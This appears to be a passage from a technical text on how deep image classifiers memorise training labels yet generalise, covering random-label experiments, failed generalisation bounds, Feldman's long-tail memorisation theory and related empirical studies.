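The first step is to choose a so that every image gets a different number. This is possible because the images are distinct, and almost any random choice works. The next step is to sort the images by their numbers and place one threshold just below each. The image with the lowest number then activates only the first unit, the next image activates the first two, and so on. The output weights can then be set one at a time. The first weight gives the correct output for the first image. The second corrects the output for the second image without changing the first image's output, because the first image does not activate the second unit.

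For example, suppose three images have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the targets +1, −1 and +1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5w₁ = 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1 | w₂ = −8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1 | w₃ = 16 |

If the third target were −1 instead, only w₃ would change, to 12. In general, the unit outputs form a triangular matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal. Such a matrix is invertible, so the equations have a solution for any targets.

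For CIFAR-10 the theorem requires 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The ten classes can be coded as the numbers 0 to 9. The resulting network would be useless on new images, because it reduces each picture to one arbitrary number and its output zigzags between the targets. A variant of the construction spreads the units over k layers, each with a width proportional to n/k.

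Other constructions need fewer units or fewer weights. In *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) recall Eric Baum's 1988 result that about n/d simple on-off units can fit any two-class labelling of points in general position, meaning without special alignments. Four times as many ReLU units can fit arbitrary numerical labels. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this means 17 on-off units or 68 ReLU units, though each has thousands of weights.

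Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of weights needed to memorise n points to roughly the square root of n, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the points are not too close together. They also proved that such a network needs very precise weights, because the weights have to store all the labels. For example, 50,000 two-class labels contain 50,000 bits, so a network with only 224 weights has to store over 220 bits per weight on average.

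Researchers know much less about how many examples convolutional networks can memorise. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) cites only one earlier theorem on the subject. An existence proof also does not establish that gradient descent will find the right weights, but the random-label experiments show that in practice it does so easily.

### Why label-blind bounds fail

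Theorists of generalisation often try to set an upper limit on the gap between training and test accuracy in advance, using only the type of network and the training method. In the random-label test, the small Inception network had a gap of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, although the architecture, images and training settings were the same. Any limit that depends only on these must therefore be at least 90 points, even when the labels are true.

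Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is, and its definition closely resembles the experiment. Suppose that there are two classes, coded as +1 and −1. Toss a coin for each training image to obtain a random label σᵢ, find the function h in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average the result over all possible tosses:

R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ]

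A class containing only one function has R = 0, since its agreements and disagreements cancel out on average. A class that can fit every labelling has R = 1. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, state the resulting guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every function in the class:

true error ≤ training error + R + 3√[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

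If R is close to 1, the right-hand side is at least about 100 percent, so the bound provides no useful guarantee. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same for two-class versions of the problem. The VC dimension, an older measure, is the size of the largest set of points that the model class can label in every possible way. It also fails to provide a useful guarantee, for the same reason.

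Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a training method may reach only some of the functions a network can represent, so the network's effective capacity may be smaller than its nominal capacity. In the experiment, however, gradient descent at ordinary settings reached functions that fit random labels, so these functions cannot be left out to calculate a smaller R. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theory text, therefore holds that an informative bound must also draw on something else, such as the size of the weights, compression or the geometry of the data.

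Uniform stability is a property of the training method instead of the class of functions. A method has uniform stability β if replacing any one example in any training set changes the expected loss on any image by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then also at most β. Random labels rule out a small β. On CIFAR-10 the label memorisation of a randomly labelled image is about 0.9, which means that including the image in the training set changes the probability of an error on it by about 0.9, so β must be at least that large. Because β must hold for every training set, it is no smaller when the labels are true. Weaker versions of stability do take the data into account, but the weakest is equivalent to the original problem of bounding the generalisation gap.

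### Bounds for the functions that training picks

After 2016 many theorists looked for bounds that cover only the functions gradient descent reaches on natural data, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. These bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found two problems with this approach.

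The experiments used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with varying numbers m of training images. Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, but the calculated upper bounds on that error grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the network made about a third as many errors, while the bound became nearly five times as high. The weights moved further from their starting values as the data set grew, and this movement counts as complexity in the bounds. These runs updated the weights after every image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

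They also prove that, in certain cases, no refinement of the hypothesis class can help. In their simplest example, each input has a short signal part, which indicates its label, and a very long part of Gaussian noise. A linear classifier takes one gradient step on m such inputs. Its weights on the noise part are then a sum of the noise vectors from all the training inputs, each multiplied by its input's label.

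For any input, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct answer. For a training input, the noise contributes about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that noise. If the noise has many more dimensions than there are training inputs, it contributes almost nothing for a new input, so the classifier is right on nearly all new inputs. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the total to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all of these altered inputs wrong.

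Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of unrepresentative data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. Almost every data set is the reversed version of another, so there are too many reversed data sets to exclude them all. The class therefore includes a function with a true error close to 0 and an error of 100 percent on a data set that was not excluded, and the bound must be at least as large as the gap between these two errors. This holds even if the class contains only functions that training selects and that have a low test error.

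Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as they added training points, up to about 65,000. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting set also has the same distribution as ordinary data, but the network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities around the training points.

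The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which restrict the difference between training and true error in both directions, though Nagarajan and Kolter argue that existing techniques are all of this kind or reduce to it. It doesn't exclude a useful bound for training with weight decay, and the data in both examples are artificial. The result still helps explain why compressed networks get better guarantees than the original networks. Setting the noise weights to zero in the linear example produces a small classifier with a good bound, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

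### Patterns before noise

The random-label test shows that networks can memorise labels when there is no pattern to learn, but it doesn't show that they memorise when there is one, since a network that can memorise may still learn the pattern instead.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise. They trained a network for one pass from 100 different starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If the network merely stored examples, all of them should be about equally hard. With real data, many examples were almost always classified correctly or almost always misclassified, so some were much easier than others. With noise images, the differences in difficulty were no larger than chance would produce. With random labels on real images, the differences fell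 in between, which suggests that the network made some use of patterns the images share.

They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after replacing 20 to 80 percent of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then declined as they fitted the wrong labels. The networks had learned the general pattern before they memorised the exceptions.

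Arpit and colleagues measured how complicated the functions became by finding the share of validation images whose predicted class would change after some tiny change to the pixels. A high share means many images lie close to a boundary between classes. The share was much higher for networks trained on noise than for those trained on real data, and it rose sharply as a network went from fitting real labels to fitting random ones.

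Their findings on regularisation qualify those of Zhang and colleagues, who had used default strengths and tested whether a network could fit random labels at all. At suitable strengths, some regularisers greatly reduced how many random labels a network fitted during training while hardly affecting its validation accuracy on real data. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training. Regularisers seem to slow memorisation more than they prevent it.

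A finished network may still retain details of individual images even if it memorised little early in training. Becker and colleagues trained a transformer on ImageNet's true labels and gave each image a second label, chosen at random from 100,000. An extra output layer, which could not influence the rest of the network, learned to predict about 70 percent of these random labels from the network's features. It failed when the network was untrained. The extra layer stored the random labels, so the result shows only that training on true labels produces features that distinguish individual images.

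### What random labels teach a network about images

Random labels contain no information about images, but the images still affect the weights of a network trained on them. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained them further on 25,000 other images. In many setups the second round went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can by itself speed up later training, but the advantage remained when they scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round.

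Maennel and colleagues trace much of the advantage to the principal components of the images, the directions in which small image patches vary most, such as overall brightness. The first layer's weights varied along the same directions as the patches. They prove that this must happen on average for Gaussian inputs, because neither the random starting weights nor the labels favour any direction, so any preferred direction must come from the inputs. They observed the same alignment on real photographs, with both random and true labels.

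To check that alignment causes the faster training, they skipped pretraining on random labels and drew new first-layer filters at random with the same variances and correlations as the trained ones. In a simple convolutional network, this reproduced almost all of the gain. They then calculated starting weights for all three convolutional layers of another network directly from the images. After 100 training steps on true labels, this network reached 40 percent test accuracy, compared with 31 percent from ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56 and 53 percent.

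Training on random labels can also do harm. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the second round of training was slower than training from scratch. Units in the later layers had become so specialised that many no longer responded to new images, which left less of the network available for the new task. Wider networks were less affected. In both the faster and the slower example, networks later trained on true labels had lower final test accuracy than those trained from scratch.

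### Agreement on training images and disagreement elsewhere

Two networks that memorise the same random labels might still classify new images alike, for instance by giving each one the label of the training image it most resembles. Attri and Guth (2026) tested this in *Memorization in image classification* by training three sets of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one set with true labels, one with random labels and one with random pixels. The networks within each set differed only in their starting weights.

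The networks that had memorised random labels eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images they disagreed more and more as training went on, while each became more confident in its answers. When further runs varied the starting weights, the predicted labels for a given test image were spread evenly over the ten classes. The networks trained on true labels disagreed far less. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had similarly concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

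All 20 networks fit the same 50,000 labels, but their predictions on other images depend largely on their starting weights, which makes this a very pure case of under-determination. Networks may still use some inductive bias when they memorise, although Attri and Guth suggest that they use none. On random pixels, the networks disagreed about as much as 20 equally confident but independent guessers would, but with random labels on real photographs they disagreed somewhat less. The alignment that Maennel and colleagues found also shows that real images shape the weights even when the labels are random.

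Attri and Guth then varied the number of training images n from 3,125 to 50,000 and counted how many times a network had to see each image before it had learned 95 percent of the labels. One might expect more random labels to get in each other's way. Instead, the number of presentations per image fell, roughly as

presentations = a + b/n.

With a fixed batch size, *a* was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while *b* was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. For random labels, the formula gives about 59 presentations per image with the smallest training set and 36 with the largest.

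The similar values of b suggest a start-up phase of similar length in each case. At 108 images per batch, 75,000 presentations amount to about 700 weight updates, which are spread over more images in a larger data set. This would fit the slow start that Zhang and colleagues saw with random labels. Learning what photographs look like cannot fully explain the phase, because it was just as long for random pixels. Nor can a fixed number of updates, because the number of presentations for random labels still fell when Attri and Guth raised the batch size and the step size in proportion to n, which kept the number of updates per pass constant. They do not identify the mechanism.

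Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite in fully connected networks, where the number of passes needed to fit noise rose substantially with the size of the data set. Their result may differ because they used a different architecture, replaced images with noise instead of randomising labels, or waited for 100 percent accuracy instead of 95. The number of passes must eventually rise in any network of fixed size, because its weights can store only a limited number of labels. Attri and Guth found that larger sets of random labels required wider networks.

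Attri and Guth used one simple architecture and one data set, and all their reported experiments took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor. They ran each combination of width, data size and training settings only once, so each curve is based on at most five points. Some of the random-pixel runs were unstable or did not finish within 100 passes. They present the formula as a compact description of these runs, not as a general scaling law.

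## Memorised images in ordinary training

A network trained on true labels, unlike one trained on random labels, could in principle predict every label from patterns that many images share. To measure how much networks memorise anyway, *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduced the label memorisation score, mem(i). This is how much more likely a network is to label image i correctly when the image is in the training set than when it is left out. The paper also gave a theory of why memorising might improve accuracy on new images.

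Ordinary classifiers memorise a lot by this measure. The average score equals the expected generalisation gap, so it is about 0.24 for a network that fits all its training labels and classifies 76 percent of new images correctly, which is roughly the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. It is less clear whether this memorisation is useful.

### Why rare images might be worth memorising

Feldman's argument starts from the variety within a class. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky, and each kind of picture forms a subpopulation. A few subpopulations are common, and the many rare ones form the long tail. A training set will contain exactly one example of many of these rare subpopulations.

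A network can fit such a single example only by memorising it if nothing else in the training set indicates its label. The benefit depends on how common the subpopulation is. If it makes up about one in n of all images, memorising its one example can add about 1/n to accuracy, because the network may then label the whole subpopulation correctly. If it is a hundred times rarer, the gain is negligible. The two cases look the same in the training set, where each contributes one unusual image, so a training method that avoids memorising the useless examples also fails to memorise the useful ones.

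The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. When an isolated image has a label that is more likely to be right than any alternative, accepting the label improves accuracy on average, even though some of these labels are wrong. When a mislabelled image comes from a common subpopulation, the labels of similar images show the error, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can reduce accuracy.

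Suppose a training set has n = 10,000 images, of which 89 percent come from common subpopulations and the rest from two kinds of rare subpopulation. A subpopulation with frequency α has exactly one training image with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1).

| | Rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected number with exactly one training image | 368 | 99 |
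| Accuracy at stake in those, in percentage points | 3.68 | 0.01 |

A classifier that misclassifies all 467 single examples and their subpopulations loses about 3.7 points of accuracy. Memorising the 99 extremely rare ones adds almost no accuracy, but nobody can tell which ones they are.

Feldman's theorem puts this in general form:

error − lowest achievable error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the classifier gets wrong)

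Here τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that have exactly one training image. In the example it is 3.69 percent divided by 467, or 0.79/n. With two classes and a 10 percent chance that each label is wrong, the added error is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which reduces it to about 3 points.

Feldman also analysed the Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed case in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training images, about 17 percent of the images are the only example of their subpopulation, and failing to fit one adds at least 0.47/n to the error. A classifier that guesses the labels of these images among ten classes gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47). The best achievable error in this case is about 15 percent.

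The theorem shows that not memorising increases a network's error, but, as *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) points out, it does not guarantee that a network that memorises will have a low error. It also assumes that fitting one image changes the network's predictions for the rest of that image's subpopulation. Feldman proves this for linear classifiers in high dimensions, provided that the subpopulations are distinct enough, and considers it likely for deep networks. The assumption cannot hold for every kind of memorising, since Attri and Guth found that networks that memorise the same random labels disagree on unseen images.

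Some early evidence that memorisation helps accuracy came from differentially private training, which formally limits how much any one example can affect the trained network and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a private model that labelled 82.7 percent of house-number photographs correctly, against 92.8 percent for the same model trained normally. However, private training usually adds noise to the weight updates, which could itself lower accuracy.

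### Estimating scores from thousands of networks

Measuring mem(i) directly would require leaving out each image in turn and retraining many times. For 50,000 images and a standard error of 0.1, this would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70 percent of the images. Every run provides evidence about every image, because each image is either in the subset or out of it. They trained 2,000 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100.

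Take an unusual photograph of a bobsled. About 1,400 of the 2,000 ImageNet networks train with it and 600 without it. If 1,372 of the 1,400 label it correctly but only 150 of the 600 do, its estimated score is

1,372/1,400 − 150/600 = 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73.

The standard error is about 0.02, nearly all of it from the smaller group.

This estimate differs slightly from Feldman's original score, because a network trained without the bobsled photograph also lacks 30 percent of the other images. Suppose an image has one near-duplicate in the training set, and a network labels the image correctly if it was trained on either of them and incorrectly otherwise. Leaving out the image alone makes no difference, so mem(i) is 0. But about 30 percent of the networks trained without the image also lack the near-duplicate, so the estimate is about 0.3. A moderate score can therefore mean that the training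 set contains very few similar images rather than none.

### What memorised images contribute

About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Images with scores near zero looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the 32 percent and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size.

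That comparison is fairly weak support for the theory. A memorised image was worth only about 1.3 times as much as a random one, and the random set itself contained many memorised images. Removing an image also removes everything the network could learn from its pixels, so the experiment measures the value of the images rather than the value of memorising their labels.

The theory predicts more specifically that many memorised images should each help with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang therefore estimated the influence of each training image on each test image, meaning how much the model's accuracy on the test image rises when the training image is included in training. They kept pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9 percent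 of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 depended strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* identified 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100, each made up of a memorised training image and a test image that it helps networks classify correctly. When 100 new networks were trained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Networks trained on random 70 percent subsets, which lack 15,000 images, scored 72.3 percent.

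The retraining confirms that the estimated influences are real, but it overstates the general value of the removed images because Feldman and Zhang had selected them for their effect on the same test images. Some pairs are also artefacts of how people collected the data. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs were mostly similar pictures from separate sources.

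There is good evidence that some memorised images help a network label similar rare images, but weaker evidence that this matters much for overall accuracy. If the influences in the ImageNet pairs add up, the minimum of 0.15 per pair implies a contribution of at least about 0.5 percentage points (1,641 × 0.15 / 50,000). The true figure could be considerably higher because the threshold excludes weaker links. *Datamodels* (2022), which studies how predictions depend on training images, describes the experiments as "some empirical support" for the theory, and that seems about right.

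### Larger and distilled networks

Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, measured memorisation on CIFAR-100 with ResNets of 8 to 110 layers, using 400 random subsets for each size. The average memorisation score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly, even though larger networks have room to store more.

Accuracy on images in the training subset rises quickly with model size until it levels off at about 100 percent. Accuracy on the images left out keeps rising, so the difference between the two shrinks and the average score starts to fall. On ImageNet, the MobileNets that Lukasik and colleagues tested did not fit all their training labels, and the average score was still rising at the largest size.

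As networks grew, more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1, which the average does not show. Lukasik and colleagues sorted CIFAR-100's images by how their scores changed with depth, first ignoring changes smaller than 0.05 and then those smaller than 0.1.

| Score as the network gets deeper | Share of images (0.05) | Share of images (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
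| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

They state in their abstract that larger networks memorise most images less. The counts do not quite support this, since scores fall, immediately or eventually, for 46 percent of images at the finer setting and 29 percent at the coarser one.

Images with roughly constant scores were mostly easy ones that no network memorised. Those with falling scores tended to be hard but correctly labelled, so deeper networks could learn them from other images. Many of those with rising scores were mislabelled or showed several things, such as a sunflower with a bee on it. For these, the prediction of the deepest network, when trained without the image, was often as reasonable as the official label. A better network more consistently predicts a different label for such an image, so it has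 to memorise the official one to fit it.

Distillation reduces this kind of memorising. A small network, the student, trains on the probabilities that a larger network, the teacher, assigns to each class. Lukasik and colleagues found that students fitted their training labels less closely than networks trained directly on the labels, but did better on images left out of training. With a 110-layer teacher and a 32-layer student, 97 percent of the images that the student memorised less had memorisation scores that rise with network depth.

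Memorising less and generalising better need not contradict the long-tail theory, because the theory concerns isolated images whose labels cannot be checked against the rest of the data. Many of the images here have labels that a good network can identify as doubtful, and Feldman expects memorising such images to be useless or harmful. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that not memorising these images leaves the student more capacity for easier ones, although they did not test that explanation separately.

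### How reliable the scores are

With enough networks, the scores are quite stable. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with two separate batches of 2,000 runs, the sets of memorised images agreed closely. The influence estimates were noisier. The batches produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82 percent of each set appeared in the other. Architectures with similar accuracy gave similar scores, which fits with the changes that Lukasik and colleagues found across model sizes. A score therefore depends on the data set and training method as well as the image.

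Measures that need less computation are less dependable. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) compares many ways of scoring how hard a training image is. It reports that one shared direction accounts for 85 percent of the variation in scores between images. It also reports that an image's score can vary a lot between training runs, and that some images' scores vary more than others.

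*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) examines a related measure, how often a network classifies an image correctly during training and later misclassifies it. These counts had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.59 between runs on the same images, depending on the setup. An earlier version of the paper reported correlations near zero because it matched images by their position in the list, and the lists differed between runs.

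A measure can correlate highly with the memorisation score and still be a poor substitute for it. Lukasik and colleagues examined two popular measures, the average probability that a network gives to the correct label during training and the layer depth at which its prediction settles. Both correlate well with memorisation, but neither shows the split into low and high scores. Influence functions, which use the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an image without retraining, do worse. Usynin and colleagues report that these estimates correlate poorly with the true effects in deep networks, and recommend retraining wherever there is enough computing power.

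The threshold above which an image counts as memorised is also a choice. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) calls the usual value of 0.25 "rather arbitrary", though its general trends held at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. It also finds that the average memorisation score and the share of images above 0.25 both rise with the number of classes. A figure such as ImageNet's 32 percent therefore cannot be generalised to other data sets.

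### Suppressing memorisation during training

Removing images is an indirect test of whether memorising them helps. A better test would keep the images but prevent the network from memorising them, and Becker and colleagues (July 2026) tried this. They took the extra output layer that had predicted about 70 percent of the random labels given to ImageNet images, and added a penalty that grew as this layer became more confident of the random label assigned to an image. The extra layer was still trained to predict the labels, while the penalty affected only the rest of the network, pushing it towards features from which the labels could not be predicted.

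With a well-chosen penalty, test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5 percent, while training accuracy fell. Ten extra layers, each with its own set of random labels, raised test accuracy to 69.2 percent. As a control, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels on every pass, so that no layer could learn them, and the gain disappeared.

On CIFAR-100, the same method reduced a convolutional network's test accuracy even with a weak penalty, but left its training accuracy unchanged. A transformer trained on CIFAR-100 responded in the same way, so the difference seems to come from the data.

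Becker and colleagues attribute this to how densely the training images sample each class. When a class has many examples, the features they share are probably features of the class. Forcing the network to rely on shared features then helps, and the network loses little except its memory of odd or mislabelled images. When a class has too few examples, they may share features by accident. A network that cannot use the details of individual images has to rely on these accidental features, even though a new image might closely resemble one it could have memorised.

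Three further experiments support the explanation to varying degrees. When Becker and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet, the benefit of the penalty vanished, although networks memorised more on the smaller sets. When they corrupted some of the training labels, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially, as it should if it mainly blocks useless memorising. With a tenth of the labels corrupted, it reduced the fit to the wrong labels much more than the fit to the intact ones. (Memorised wrong labels may also contribute to adversarial examples, which a later section takes up.)

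The most direct test used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training images than others but the test set is unchanged. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, though it sometimes did better on larger classes. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's warning that limiting memorisation will hurt under-represented groups the most.

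But Feldman's theory describes subpopulations with a single example, not classes with 79 images. The penalty was also ten times as strong as the best setting for full ImageNet, which may explain part of the damage. The number of images per class can't fully explain it either, because the penalty also did damage on CIFAR-100, which has 500 per class. Near-duplicates are part of the reason, since the penalty did less damage on ciFAIR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 in which new pictures replace the test images that duplicate training images.

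It is also unclear how much memorisation the penalty prevented. A new layer trained on top of the finished ImageNet network could predict only about 15 percent of the random labels, so the last layer's features had changed. However, the random labels became easier to predict in layers 2 to 6. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to all 12 layers, memorisation fell throughout the network but test accuracy did not improve. The 1.5-point gain therefore came as much from moving memorisation to earlier layers as from reducing it.

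Feldman and Zhang's scores measure whether a network needs to train on an image in order to label it, while the extra layer's success measures whether the features identify the image. Averaged over 50 networks for each image, the two had a correlation of only 0.08 on CIFAR-100, although repeated measurements of the extra layer's success agreed well with each other, at about 0.9. Becker and colleagues point out that if two images closely resemble each other but nothing else in the data, both would get low memorisation scores even if a network stored each of them, because it could label either one after training on the other.

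Most memorisation evidently happens in the layers that compute the features. Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its features and retraining only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The features of a memorised image had already moved close to those of other images in its class, so the last layer could label it correctly even when the subset left it out.

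### When an exception helps and when it hurts

Feldman's theory requires that what a network learns from a rare image carries over to similar ones. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that it can also help with combinations of features that never occurred in training. They prove this for a linear model in which each input combines a few features, some of which appear only once in the data. If the model has already learned the weights of the common features in an input, that input determines the weight of its one rare feature, just as one extra image determined the weight c in the three-pixel example. Once the model has learned the weights of two rare features, it can handle an input that contains both.

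They also trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, and mixed in unfamiliar characters that each appeared once. A network that processed each picture separately before combining the results could handle new inputs containing two of these characters, but not when strong weight decay kept it from memorising. A network that processed all three pictures together did much worse, so the benefit of memorising depends on the architecture.

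Memorisation can also hide a failure to learn. If nearly every training photograph of a ship shows water, a network can label most of them by the water and memorise the few ships in dry dock. The training loss is then close to zero, and nothing in the objective pushes the network to recognise hulls. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) analyse this combination of a misleading correlation and memorised exceptions, and conclude that it does more harm than the correlation alone. Feldman's argument does not apply here, because memorising the dry-dock photographs does not help the network classify other ships in dry dock.

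One sign of the problem is that a network does badly on exceptions it has not trained on. Bayat and colleagues use this sign to correct the problem. They get predictions for each training image from a reference model that has not seen it, then counter the shortcut by giving more weight in training to the images that model gets wrong. *FairDropout* (2025) is based on a similar hypothesis, that memorising single examples less will reduce reliance on misleading correlations, even if nobody has marked which images are the exceptions.

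The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that the benefits Feldman describes also depend on a low rate of wrong labels, and that memorised errors may lower accuracy when the rate is high.

### A rule and its exceptions in one network

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study how a network can store exceptions to a rule without damaging the rule, using a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is +1 or −1 according to a fixed rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. With probability ε, the label is instead chosen at random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, and they call it a fact. The learner is not told which labels are facts.

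They measure two errors: the share of the facts that the model gets wrong, and the share of new inputs on which it breaks the rule. If ε is 0.1 and there are 10,000 examples, about 1,000 are facts, and about 500 of those contradict the rule by chance. A model that has learned only the rule therefore gets about half of the facts wrong but makes no errors on new inputs. A lookup table that answers at random on inputs it hasn't stored gets every fact right but breaks the rule on about half of the new inputs.

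To the learner, facts are equivalent to label noise that reverses a share ε/2 of the labels, except that a good model must reproduce the facts. Most earlier theoretical work examined only whether a model can fit noise and still be accurate on new inputs.

The linear example of Nagarajan and Kolter shows how one model can both generalise and memorise. An input's signal part contributed 4 towards the correct answer, and for training inputs only, its noise part contributed another 32. If one label in twenty is wrong, the wrong labels partly cancel the right ones, and the signal's contribution drops to 3.6. For a mislabelled training input, the signal then contributes 3.6 towards the true label, but the noise contributes 32 towards the given one, so the model reproduces the error. For a new input, the stored noise contributes almost nothing, so the signal determines the prediction. The model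 can therefore use each input's noise to store an exception without disturbing the others.

The model needs spare capacity for this, and a designer has to decide how to use it. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel methods, which classify an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training inputs. With almost no regularisation, every non-linear kernel they considered could fit all the labels. More regularisation often improved accuracy on new inputs but made the model store fewer facts. In one standard method, many kernels reached the best possible accuracy on new inputs once the regularisation was tuned, but far fewer did so while also storing every fact.

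Unlike the rare images in Feldman's theory, these facts never help with new inputs, so the model explains how storing exceptions can be harmless but not why it would be useful. In a version of the task built from CIFAR-10 images, fixed kernels still showed the trade-off between learning the rule and memorising the facts. Deeper networks, which learn features during training, memorised the facts and did better on new images.

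## Why training picks a function that generalises

There are 10 to the power of 10,000 ways to label CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A large network can fit random labels, so it can presumably produce nearly any of these labellings while also fitting every training label. Almost all of them are about 10% accurate, yet training regularly produces one that is more than 80% accurate. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) describe the puzzle this way in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* and look for the answer in inductive bias, which is whatever makes training more likely to produce some functions than others, among those that fit the training data. The bias could come from the optimiser, the way weights translate into functions, the architecture or data augmentation.

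### Gradient descent and the smallest fit

For a linear model, one can derive the optimiser's preference exactly. Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between the output w·x and the label y. Each step on a training image x then changes the weights by a multiple of that image:

new w = w − η·(w·x − y)·x

Here η is the step size. In the three-pixel example, the training images were (1, 0, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1, 0) with label −1, and every weight vector (1, −1, c) fitted them. Suppose training starts from (0, 0, 0) with η = 0.5. Training on the first image moves w₁ to 0.5, then on later passes to 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. Training on the second image moves w₂ towards −1 in the same way. The third pixel is 0 in both images, so no step changes w₃, and training ends at c = 0. If w₃ had started at −3, it would have stayed there, so the result depends on the starting weights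 as well as the optimiser.

With any number of training images, weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of those images. If the images are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the labels, and it is the shortest weight vector that does. To see why, write any other fit as w + v. Both fits give the same outputs on the training images, so v·xᵢ = 0 for every training image xᵢ. Since w is a sum of those images, v is perpendicular to w as well, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

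‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖².

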